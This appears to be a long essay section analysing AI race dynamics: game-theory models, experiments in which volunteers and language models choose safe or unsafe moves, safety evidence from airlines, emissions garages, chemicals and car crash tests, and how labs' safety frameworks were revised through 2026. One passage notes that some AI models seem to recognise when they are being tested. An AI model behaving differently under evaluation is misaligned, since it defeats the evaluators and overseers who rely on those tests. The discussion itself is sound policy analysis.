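In a variant of the original model, suppose the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down. No team would then choose less than 0.3, so the leader can always set its safety at 0.3 plus its lead and stay in first place. With a lead of 0.1 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 in the original model to 0.4. Competition doesn't reduce the first 0.3, but any safety beyond that is as exposed to it as before.

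Competition probably wears down much of the work aimed at catastrophic risk, because waiting for outside testers takes time and keeping a finished model off the market costs revenue. A company that cites its reliable products as proof of caution may be showing only the caution that competition would have produced anyway. Research can make more of this work survive competition, since a quicker test or a less expensive safeguard makes it easier for every developer that adopts it to be careful.

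The models also assume that the winner takes most of the prize. At present, several AI companies earn large revenues, and a company in second place can still do very well. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that means a low e, which allows more caution for any given lead. Leading labs may still behave as though e were high, because they think a system that improves itself could give one company a permanent lead. The pressure comes from what companies believe about the prize, so even a mistaken belief would wear down their caution.

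Finally, Armstrong and colleagues assume that all the danger comes when the winner launches its AI. Real developers release a series of models, and smaller accidents can warn them before a large one. Danger can also build up over time, as in Gan's model, where part of the risk accrues every month that a dangerous model is in use and part comes from each step to a more capable one. Safety research gradually reduces both. Slowing down helps if enough safety research happens in the extra months. If all the danger came from having such models in use, and safety research made no progress, a slower race would be riskier because the dangerous period would last longer.

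The danger can continue after one side wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. Each side then takes less care, because the other side gets part of the benefit of its precautions. Suppose a leader launches a powerful system with a safety level of 0.8, and a follower launches its own a year later at the same level. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both launches go well is only 64%. Keeping the more careful company in front makes the first launch safer, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the second unless the leader uses its position to make the follower safer or to stop it.

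## Experiments and evidence from other industries

The models of racing predict large swings in caution, but they rest on assumptions about how people respond to a rival. Two experiments published in 2026 observed how players behaved in such a race. The studies of real firms are older and mostly stronger, but they cover airlines, garages, chemical plants and cars rather than AI. Competition made some of these industries less safe and at least one safer.

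### Volunteers in a race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and matched them in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company that was developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company one step forward, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in the round itself, whatever the rival did:

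| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, there was a 20% chance that each round would be the last, which gives nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The danger of playing Unsafe was a setback that wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. Its probability was

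q = p × (share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe),

where p, the maximum risk, was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The loser faced no setback.

Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time both in the group with a maximum risk of 60% and in the group with a maximum risk of 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly registered their prediction that people would play more safely at 90%. A player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, made no detectable difference to choices in the race, though they had expected it to. They added a 10% group later, and players there chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

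The rules of the game help explain the first failure. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points. Only a player who chose Unsafe in every round would face the full 90% risk.

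After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest was that people imitated their rivals. In the fullest statistical model, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (e^0.607, where 0.607 is the coefficient). Someone who would choose Unsafe half the time after a rival's safe move would choose it about 65% of the time after an unsafe one.

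The evidence on being ahead is much weaker and gives little support to the title claim of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*. In the same model, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and leaving out each player's first move raised it to 0.113. In simpler versions of the model, players who were ahead appeared slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was not statistically significant.

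Even the imitation result depends on the statistical model. The type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered gives each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, which accounts for some of the resemblance between partners. In that analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last move drops to 0.282 (p = 0.057), meaning the odds of unsafe play are about 1.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one.

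These findings are exploratory, because the researchers chose what to test after seeing the data. With enough variables and models to choose from, something will usually look significant by chance. Twenty independent tests on noise have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The imitation effect is probably real, but we shouldn't rely much on its estimated size until researchers have predicted the effect in advance and found it again.

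The experiment also can't show whether competition made anyone less safe, because every participant had a rival. And the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI company that cuts corners endangers people who have no share in the prize. People who gamble freely with their own £2 may be more careful with other people's lives.

Generalizing from volunteers to companies is even harder. The session took about 20 minutes and paid £2 plus a bonus of at most £5. A company has months to decide, staff who can object, and a board and investors to answer to. It also usually has to guess what its rival is doing, whereas the volunteers saw their rival's last move on the screen. These differences could make a company more careful than the volunteers or less so. The experiment fits the race models' assumption that people match a rival's risks, but it adds very little to our confidence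 that AI labs will do the same.

### Language models and role-players

Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), in which seven language models played the same two-company race. The paper compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human volunteers.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
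| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| Human volunteers | 56% |
| Gemini models (Google) | 73–83% |

The two OpenAI models are 37 points apart, so this table doesn't reliably show that Anthropic is more cautious than Google. The results also depended heavily on a short description of the player's attitude to risk. When Pham and colleagues told models that they were running a company whose executive liked risk, rather than one who avoided it, the share of Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 points, depending on the model, which is at least as large as most of the gaps between companies.

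The models may not have understood the game either. When Pham and colleagues tested a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. They didn't give this test to the seven models in the table, so we don't know how many were weighing the risks and how many were reacting to the word "unsafe".

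In most race models, extra rivals make everyone less careful. Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither chose it steadily more often as players were added. But the points on offer also changed with the number of players, so this isn't a clean test of the theory. The experiment is more useful as a warning about using simulated companies to forecast what real ones will do.

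Human role-players can make more realistic decisions, because they can negotiate, lie and form alliances. In the tabletop exercise *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI developers, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, that are trying to build AI that would transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three senior facilitators who had run 43 games, nearly 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

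The facilitators said that the companies usually ended up racing each other, and that the people playing them stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority in private. If real companies behave this way, published policies and scorecards would overstate their caution. Players could agree to slow down, but they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. Cooperation usually happened only when a government imposed it, for instance by nationalising the developers or partnering with them.

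Leads in the games also tended to disappear. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, and stealing a rival's model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. A company that gives up safety to stay ahead may therefore still lose its lead to theft. When one bloc seemed likely to win, the losing side sometimes used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Giving the lead to a careful developer would not make anyone safer if it provoked an attack.

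But these are recollections, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not compare the games with versions that had different rules. The designers made the exercise resemble a race, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it isn't surprising that players raced. The reports of private neglect and theft are more informative, since players had other options. Still, players knew nobody would die, and a team with one afternoon to win has less reason to protect its reputation than a company that hopes to be in business in ten years.

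### Airlines that earn less

Real firms do have reputations to protect, and the airline industry has kept good records of its accidents for decades. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether they had more accidents after less profitable years. An airline short of money might put off maintenance, train its crews less or keep old aircraft in service longer.

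Rose modelled the number of accidents an airline could expect in a year as

departures × exp(a + b × last year's profit margin + other factors),

where a negative b means that more profitable airlines have fewer accidents. The other factors included the length of flights, the airline's experience, and routes in Alaska, where flying was much more dangerous. Using the previous year's profit reduces the chance of getting the cause backwards, because an accident can itself cost an airline a lot of money.

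With b estimated at −0.969, a rise of 7.6 percentage points in the margin (one standard deviation) cut the expected accident rate by 7.4%. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. The result is therefore unlikely to arise because some airlines have good managers who both earn profits and prevent accidents.

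Among smaller airlines, the same rise in profit went with roughly 15% to 21% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. The accident figures alone were too imprecise to prove that size mattered, but separate data on hazardous incidents from 1981 to 1986 showed a similar pattern. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have differed because they could borrow more easily or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, watched them more closely.

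Competition is distinct from low profit. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes, which let in new competitors. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. This is a counterexample to claim B, at least where a regulator sets minimum safety standards, since the FAA's safety rules still applied.

A later study suggests the link with profit is more complicated. Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, and his university, BYU, reports that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal and a small saving could decide whether it got there. If AI companies behave similarly, we should worry more about a lab that could be first if it skipped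 two weeks of testing than about one that is too far behind to catch up.

### Garages that compete on leniency

The clearest evidence that competition can weaken safety comes from car emissions tests. New York State requires cars to pass a regular test and licenses private garages to run it. A garage that passes a dirty car pleases the owner, who may come back for repairs worth thousands of dollars, while everyone else breathes the exhaust. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less.

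In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They compared the pass rates of similar cars at sites with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, taking account of model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each extra site nearby raised the pass rate by between 0.07 and 0.12 percentage points, depending on the controls. About 7% of cars fail, so even at the lower figure, one more nearby rival means that about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passes instead.

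Areas with many garages might differ from areas with few in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues made a second comparison. Some sites test only their owner's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, and have no customers to lose. Those sites did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Competition also had little effect on leniency towards luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Leniency increased most for older models, whose computer checks are easier to cheat. These results suggest that the leniency came from competition for customers rather than from some other feature of areas with many garages.

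Newcomers were more lenient than established garages when they faced competition. This is some of the most direct evidence from any industry that later entrants take less care. But these newcomers had few customers and could not offer a cheaper test, so leniency was one of the few ways to attract business. A new AI company can compete on price, and many do. Bennett and colleagues also cite a theoretical model in which newcomers break rules to get established and obey them once they have something to lose. Under that model, a careless follower might become more careful after taking the lead.

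New York did punish garages that cheated. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some undercover, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Garages still competed on leniency, presumably because most expected to get away with it.

### A chemical industry programme without penalties

Companies sometimes try to avoid a race by agreeing on common standards. American chemical manufacturers did this with Responsible Care, a programme their trade association adopted in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with their neighbours. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members who ignored the codes.

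King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare the plants of chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme with those of non-members, adjusting for plant size and the kind of chemicals made. Members did not cut their pollution faster than non-members, and there were signs that they cut it more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join, and membership gave them a share in a better reputation whether or not they reduced their pollution.

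Two later studies, published by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger in 2013, tried to correct for the kinds of company that joined the programme. They found that joining raised a plant's pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut accidents by more than half. One explanation is that companies had their own reasons to follow shared advice on preventing accidents, even though nobody enforced it. An explosion destroys a company's equipment and kills its workers, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

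AI companies' voluntary commitments most resemble the early version of this programme. Companies will probably adopt the parts that protect their own business, such as securing model weights against theft. They are less likely to keep promises that mainly protect outsiders, unless someone checks compliance and penalises violations.

### Crash tests that buyers can read

The car industry shows that competitors can also push one another towards safety. Buyers can't tell by looking at a car how it will hold up in a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, buys cars, crashes them under identical conditions and publishes the ratings.

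In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a test in which only the front corner of a car hits a barrier, as when a driver clips a tree or a pole. Of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars it tested, only three earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers strengthened their designs, and within a few years good ratings were common. No federal rule required cars to pass this test, so the published ratings account for much of the improvement.

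Higher ratings also seem to mean fewer deaths. The institute estimates that drivers of cars with the top rating in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. Some of that difference may come from who buys safer cars, but it is large enough that better design probably explains much of it.

Crash-test ratings worked because carmakers could not choose the tester or pay it for a better result, and because anyone could compare the scores. Buyers also benefited personally from safer cars. Insurers had a reason to fund the tests because they pay claims after crashes.

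Even so, some manufacturers improved only what the institute measured. Its corner test originally struck the driver's side. In 2016 it repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had the top rating for the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The institute then started rating the passenger's side too, and manufacturers had to improve it. A public test can raise safety for years if the tester keeps looking for what it misses.

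### What carries over to AI

The four industries differ in whether buyers could judge safety, who suffered when it failed, and who could punish a careless firm.

| Industry | Could buyers judge safety? | Who bore most of the harm? | Who could punish a careless firm? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Poorly | Passengers, crew and the airline | A strong regulator, insurers | Slightly more accidents after low profits; no rise after deregulation |
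| Emissions tests | Yes, but they wanted leniency | The public | The state, through audits | More rivals, more leniency |
| Chemicals | Hardly | Neighbours for pollution; workers and the firm for many accidents | Nobody within the early programme | Fewer accidents, but no faster cuts in pollution |
| Cars | Yes, from published ratings | The people in the car | Buyers, by choosing another car | Rivals improved their designs |

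AI products resemble cars when the customer notices the harm, such as a coding agent deleting files. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top" in which labs copy one another's precautions, and this is most likely to happen with harms like these.

The danger of catastrophe is different because customers can't protect themselves by choosing a careful supplier. A safer car protects its buyer even if everyone else buys a worse one, but buying from the most careful AI lab doesn't protect anyone if another lab loses control of a powerful model. So even a perfectly accurate public rating of catastrophic risk would give buyers only a moral reason to act on it. Some will, as some people pay more for clean electricity, but the carmakers' experience suggests that ratings work best when buyers want safety for themselves.

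Some customers may want less caution. When a model refuses a request, the user can try a competitor's model, just as a driver whose car fails an emissions test can try another testing station. Most of these users, like most of these drivers, mean no harm. But if a lab loses business each time its safeguards block a legitimate request, it will be tempted to loosen them, and some dangerous requests will then get through too.

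Liability makes AI companies pay for some of the harm they cause, but not the full cost of a catastrophe. Insurance has a similar limit. Insurers funded crash tests because they expected to pay for crashes, but they have much less reason to fund similar tests for disasters too large for any insurer to cover. A law requiring developers to insure against smaller but still serious harms could give them some incentive to be careful, because insurers would charge careless labs more.

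The emissions study applies most directly to the outside evaluators who check AI models. If a lab can choose its evaluator and switch after a harsh report, evaluators are in the same position as New York's garages. Even without taking bribes or lying, they might give the lab the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result, because a strict evaluator would lose the contract. More competition between evaluators would make this worse. A government could instead assign evaluators, or an industry-wide levy could pay for them, so that the lab could not replace a strict one.

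Some AI models seem to recognise when they are being tested, without anyone having programmed them to, so evaluators would also need to monitor them in ordinary use. Crash testers don't have this problem, because a car behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, unless its maker has cheated, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised emissions tests.

The effects in these industries are much smaller than those in the race models. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, narrowing a leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.1 raised the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. Among American airlines, a substantial fall in profits raised accidents by about 7%. If a leading lab ran a 20% risk of catastrophe and pressure raised it by the same proportion, the risk would be about 21.4%. That increase would be serious because the harm is a catastrophe, but it would matter much less than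 the 20% risk the lab already ran.

The comparison with airlines may be too reassuring, because airlines had a regulator that could ground them and decades of accidents to learn from, and frontier labs have neither. The smaller airlines, which had more freedom to choose their own level of safety, responded two or three times as strongly to a fall in profits, and an industry with still more freedom could respond even more strongly. Also, none of these industries offered a prize that its leaders thought might last forever. The evidence is therefore a good guide to which way competition pushes firms under given rules, but a poor guide to how far it would push an AI lab.

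These cases also give only limited support to the worry about which firm leads. New garages and small airlines gave in to pressure more easily than established or large ones, which fits the fear of careless newcomers. But in both industries, an outside body held every firm, including newcomers, to the same standard. Having a careful firm in the lead was not what made cars safer or kept accidents from rising after airlines were deregulated.

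## How written safety pledges have changed

AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them at any time. The chemical companies in Responsible Care could ignore their codes without penalty, but no single member could rewrite them. In 2023, no model was close to being dangerous, so a lab could promise to stop if one became dangerous with little effect on its work. By 2026, the same promise could have set a leading lab back by months. We can test claim B fairly directly by comparing the old wording of the frameworks with the new.

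### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research centre GovAI. In the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic restated its original promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The promise applied whatever other developers did, although Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if rivals didn't adopt similar ones.

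In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. For example, it recommends that developers of a model that could dramatically speed up AI research make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor their own staff could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such a model includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. But the company says it can't guarantee, on its own, how safe AI this advanced would be.

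Anthropic's pledge still includes a duty to delay, in an appendix about competitors. The duty applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
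| Rivals are close, with strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| Rivals are close, and at least one has not shown this | No commitment to delay |

Claim C depends on a written promise to use a lead for safety, and the first row contains one. But Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead, and it judges for itself whether it has one. The promise also ends when the lead does, so the company never commits to falling behind.

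The situation in the third row looks most likely. Open models trail the leaders by only four to eight months, and other closed developers may be closer. For the second row to apply, Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor with such a model, so one careless company is enough to release it from the commitment. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of showing that it had contained the risk, all five would do so only 33% of the time.

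Anthropic has since softened this a little. In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April 2026, it added that it might pause in other situations too. It described the change as mainly a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 prevented it from pausing. The wording in version 3.4, from July, is that it "would strongly consider pausing". The six-week delay it announced in November shows that it can use this freedom, but outsiders can't hold it to a promise to consider pausing.

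### Revisions as the limits came closer

A company can also loosen a limit without dropping a pledge. Anthropic (2026) reports that its October 2024 review of the policy's first year found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and other tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. The next version extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. Rushed tests can also be worse than slightly late ones. Still, Anthropic relaxed both requirements after missing them.

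In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that the biological danger it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. This may well be right, but an outsider can't tell whether the company would have noticed the problem if it hadn't been about to apply the standard.

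The timing of version 3.0 raises a similar question. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's first threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. However, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, not to pause, and it published a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 anyway. The stricter requirements applied at a later threshold, for models that dramatically accelerate progress.

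Anthropic has since revised the definition of that acceleration twice. In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. That could mean either that the pace of progress doubled or that researchers became twice as productive. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is much harder to satisfy. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from more computing power and better methods, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain.

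Under the July version, the threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if the company sees or expects a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. If human researchers without AI tools would now make progress at half their former speed, and AI tools double that speed, overall progress stays constant and the second test isn't met, even though half the progress depends on AI. Anthropic replies that such a trend would probably continue rather than speed up, and that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. This reasoning is coherent, but the promise to delay and the strictest rule on outside review both depend on this definition, so narrowing it postpones the point at which they apply.

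Another revision, in May 2026, made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons harder to cross in one way and easier in another. A model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist, where previously it only had to help a team significantly. But the threshold now covers weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, while the February wording covered only those that could do far more.

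### OpenAI's two kinds of condition

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more radical promise than any of these. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter also said that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, an early form of claim C.

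The clause would be awkward to apply today. Anthropic is close to OpenAI in capability and has a higher grade in the AI Safety Index, so anyone who believes claim A and takes the charter literally could argue that OpenAI should prepare to help its main competitor. But OpenAI alone decides when the clause's condition is met, and it could answer that nobody is near enough to AGI yet or that Anthropic doesn't share its values.

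The charter gives a careful rival as a reason to stop, but OpenAI's later safety framework allows the company to relax its limits if a rival is careless. OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of the framework by saying "we are becoming even more careful about the development of our models", and said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that after the April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if another lab had already released a similar one.

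The move from medium to high is smaller than it sounds. The 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good protections could already have counted as medium. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI argued that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models became more capable. On this point, the revision seems mostly to restate the old rule more clearly.

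A new clause lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, check that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause much less permissive than the headlines suggested. But the last condition is easy to meet when the rival has hardly any safeguards, and OpenAI decides whether it has met the others.

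OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also shortened the list of dangers. It tracks three areas of capability and no longer includes persuasion, which the first version covered. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, because the earlier framework's worst case was a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

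A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. According to OpenAI (2026), the document shows how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the EU Code of Practice, which names the same four dangers. OpenAI had chosen to stop tracking manipulation, then set tiers for it again once outside rules called for them.

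OpenAI is revising the main framework again. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the revision followed signs that OpenAI's Astra model was nearing the critical threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a finished version by early December.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some protections do much less good unless every developer of similar models adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

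Meta's first framework, from the same month, has a less obvious condition. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack until it had reduced the risk. If a rival has already released a model that can do the same thing, Meta's model isn't unique, and Meta may never have to stop. The condition makes some sense, because withholding a dangerous tool achieves less when an equivalent is already available. But each additional supplier makes the tool easier to get and harder to withdraw.

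In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies that had "weakened or voided" promises to pause unilaterally. It urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". The institute's summary doesn't include the wording each company changed, so the claim is harder to check for Google DeepMind and Meta than for the other two.

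### The argument for promising less

Anthropic gives the fullest justification. It argues in version 3.0 that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic, a leading lab, is using the argument for keeping careful labs in front to explain why it will promise less.

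Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It changed the pledge because it thought the situation likely. It could have waited, because its earlier policy already allowed for a revision if rivals behaved badly. In its defence, a promise that everyone expects a company to drop when it matters is misleading, and other people may rely on it. GovAI thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

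The argument also tends to overstate the disadvantages of falling behind. A lab in second place can still do safety research and influence others. Dario Amodei partly accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes how Anthropic's example pushes rivals to copy good practices, for instance when new recruits tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. He says the effect is stronger for the leading company but still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz responds to this concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks that even the best practice Anthropic is encouraging others to adopt is "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in speeding up the race to spread it.

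The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the weakened pledges a "moving goalpost", arguing that a safety limit has no effect if the company moves it when a model gets close. Axios concluded from the institute's findings that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

Conditions about rivals can also reinforce one another. Suppose an open-weight developer releases a high-risk model with weak safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its requirements, Google DeepMind may decide that its protections achieve less, and Anthropic can no longer find that all its competitors have contained the risk. Each company would be following its own policy. Anthropic wanted to stop the least careful developers from setting the pace, but these clauses would let them help set the safety standard.

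Conditions can also make companies more cautious. A company that promises to be careful if its rivals are careful gives them reason to expect that they won't lose the race by holding back. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, that kind of expectation can keep both firms at a safe pace. The second row of Anthropic's commitments is a promise of this kind. Such a promise works only if rivals can see when the condition is met. The institute found that the leading companies' calls for a joint slowdown also leave this open. The calls don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

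Late in 2026 OpenAI proposed shared standards that would require every company to show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies that took more precautions would then no longer be at a disadvantage, which would remove much of the excuse for taking fewer. But OpenAI didn't explain who would enforce the standards. It also suggested basing the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, which its own chief scientist says is hard to compare between labs.

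### What became stricter

As companies weakened their promises to stop, they also promised to disclose more. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must assess the overall danger and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it.

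If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' systems are already dangerous, it must describe in a written report how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, so the chief executive cannot make the decision alone. The Trust is an outside body that Anthropic created to help keep the company to its mission.

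Outside review became stronger too. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewer, which makes it harder for the company to choose a lenient one. But without such a request, a full review is compulsory only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the risk.

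Anthropic weakened one internal safeguard in July. It had promised to show complete reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, about 4% of its workforce in September, and gives the rest a version with minimal cuts. It says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The same revision requires it to disclose every cut it makes in the public version.

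Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. It has met some early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had finished an automated system for finding flaws in its biological-weapons safeguards, nearly three months ahead of schedule. A target like this can force a company to do useful work, but meeting it never requires the company to stop developing AI.

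Other companies tightened their rules in similar ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that models must now pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. It also says that OpenAI has started writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company.

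Some of these rules can slow a company down, and OpenAI says its own already do. A safety case could even be stricter than a fixed limit if reviewers demanded strong evidence. But a company that conducts its own review can also decide what counts as passing.

### Who can hold a company to its word

A change in who controls a company matters here only if someone gains or loses the power to enforce a promise. In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under an agreement with state attorneys general, a safety committee of the foundation's board can stop a release, even one that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. The committee could keep that power even if OpenAI removed any clause from its framework, but it has to be willing to use it. The institute still wants OpenAI to prevent its leaders from overruling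 the staff group that reviews safety decisions.

The conversion also made the charter's promise harder to keep. Helping a competitor build AGI first would be expensive for investors who had bought shares expecting OpenAI to win. The foundation could insist on helping, but it also owns a large stake in the business.

Anthropic has a different weak point, which is that its board must consult the Trust before changing the scaling policy but doesn't need its consent. The Trust can therefore block some risk reports but not a change to the rules for those reports. Since 19 November 2026 the company has also had public shareholders. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put its value at about $1.3 trillion by the end of that month, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost investors about $65 billion. These investors can't easily overrule the founders,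 who hold special shares, and they don't always want speed. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced the delay.

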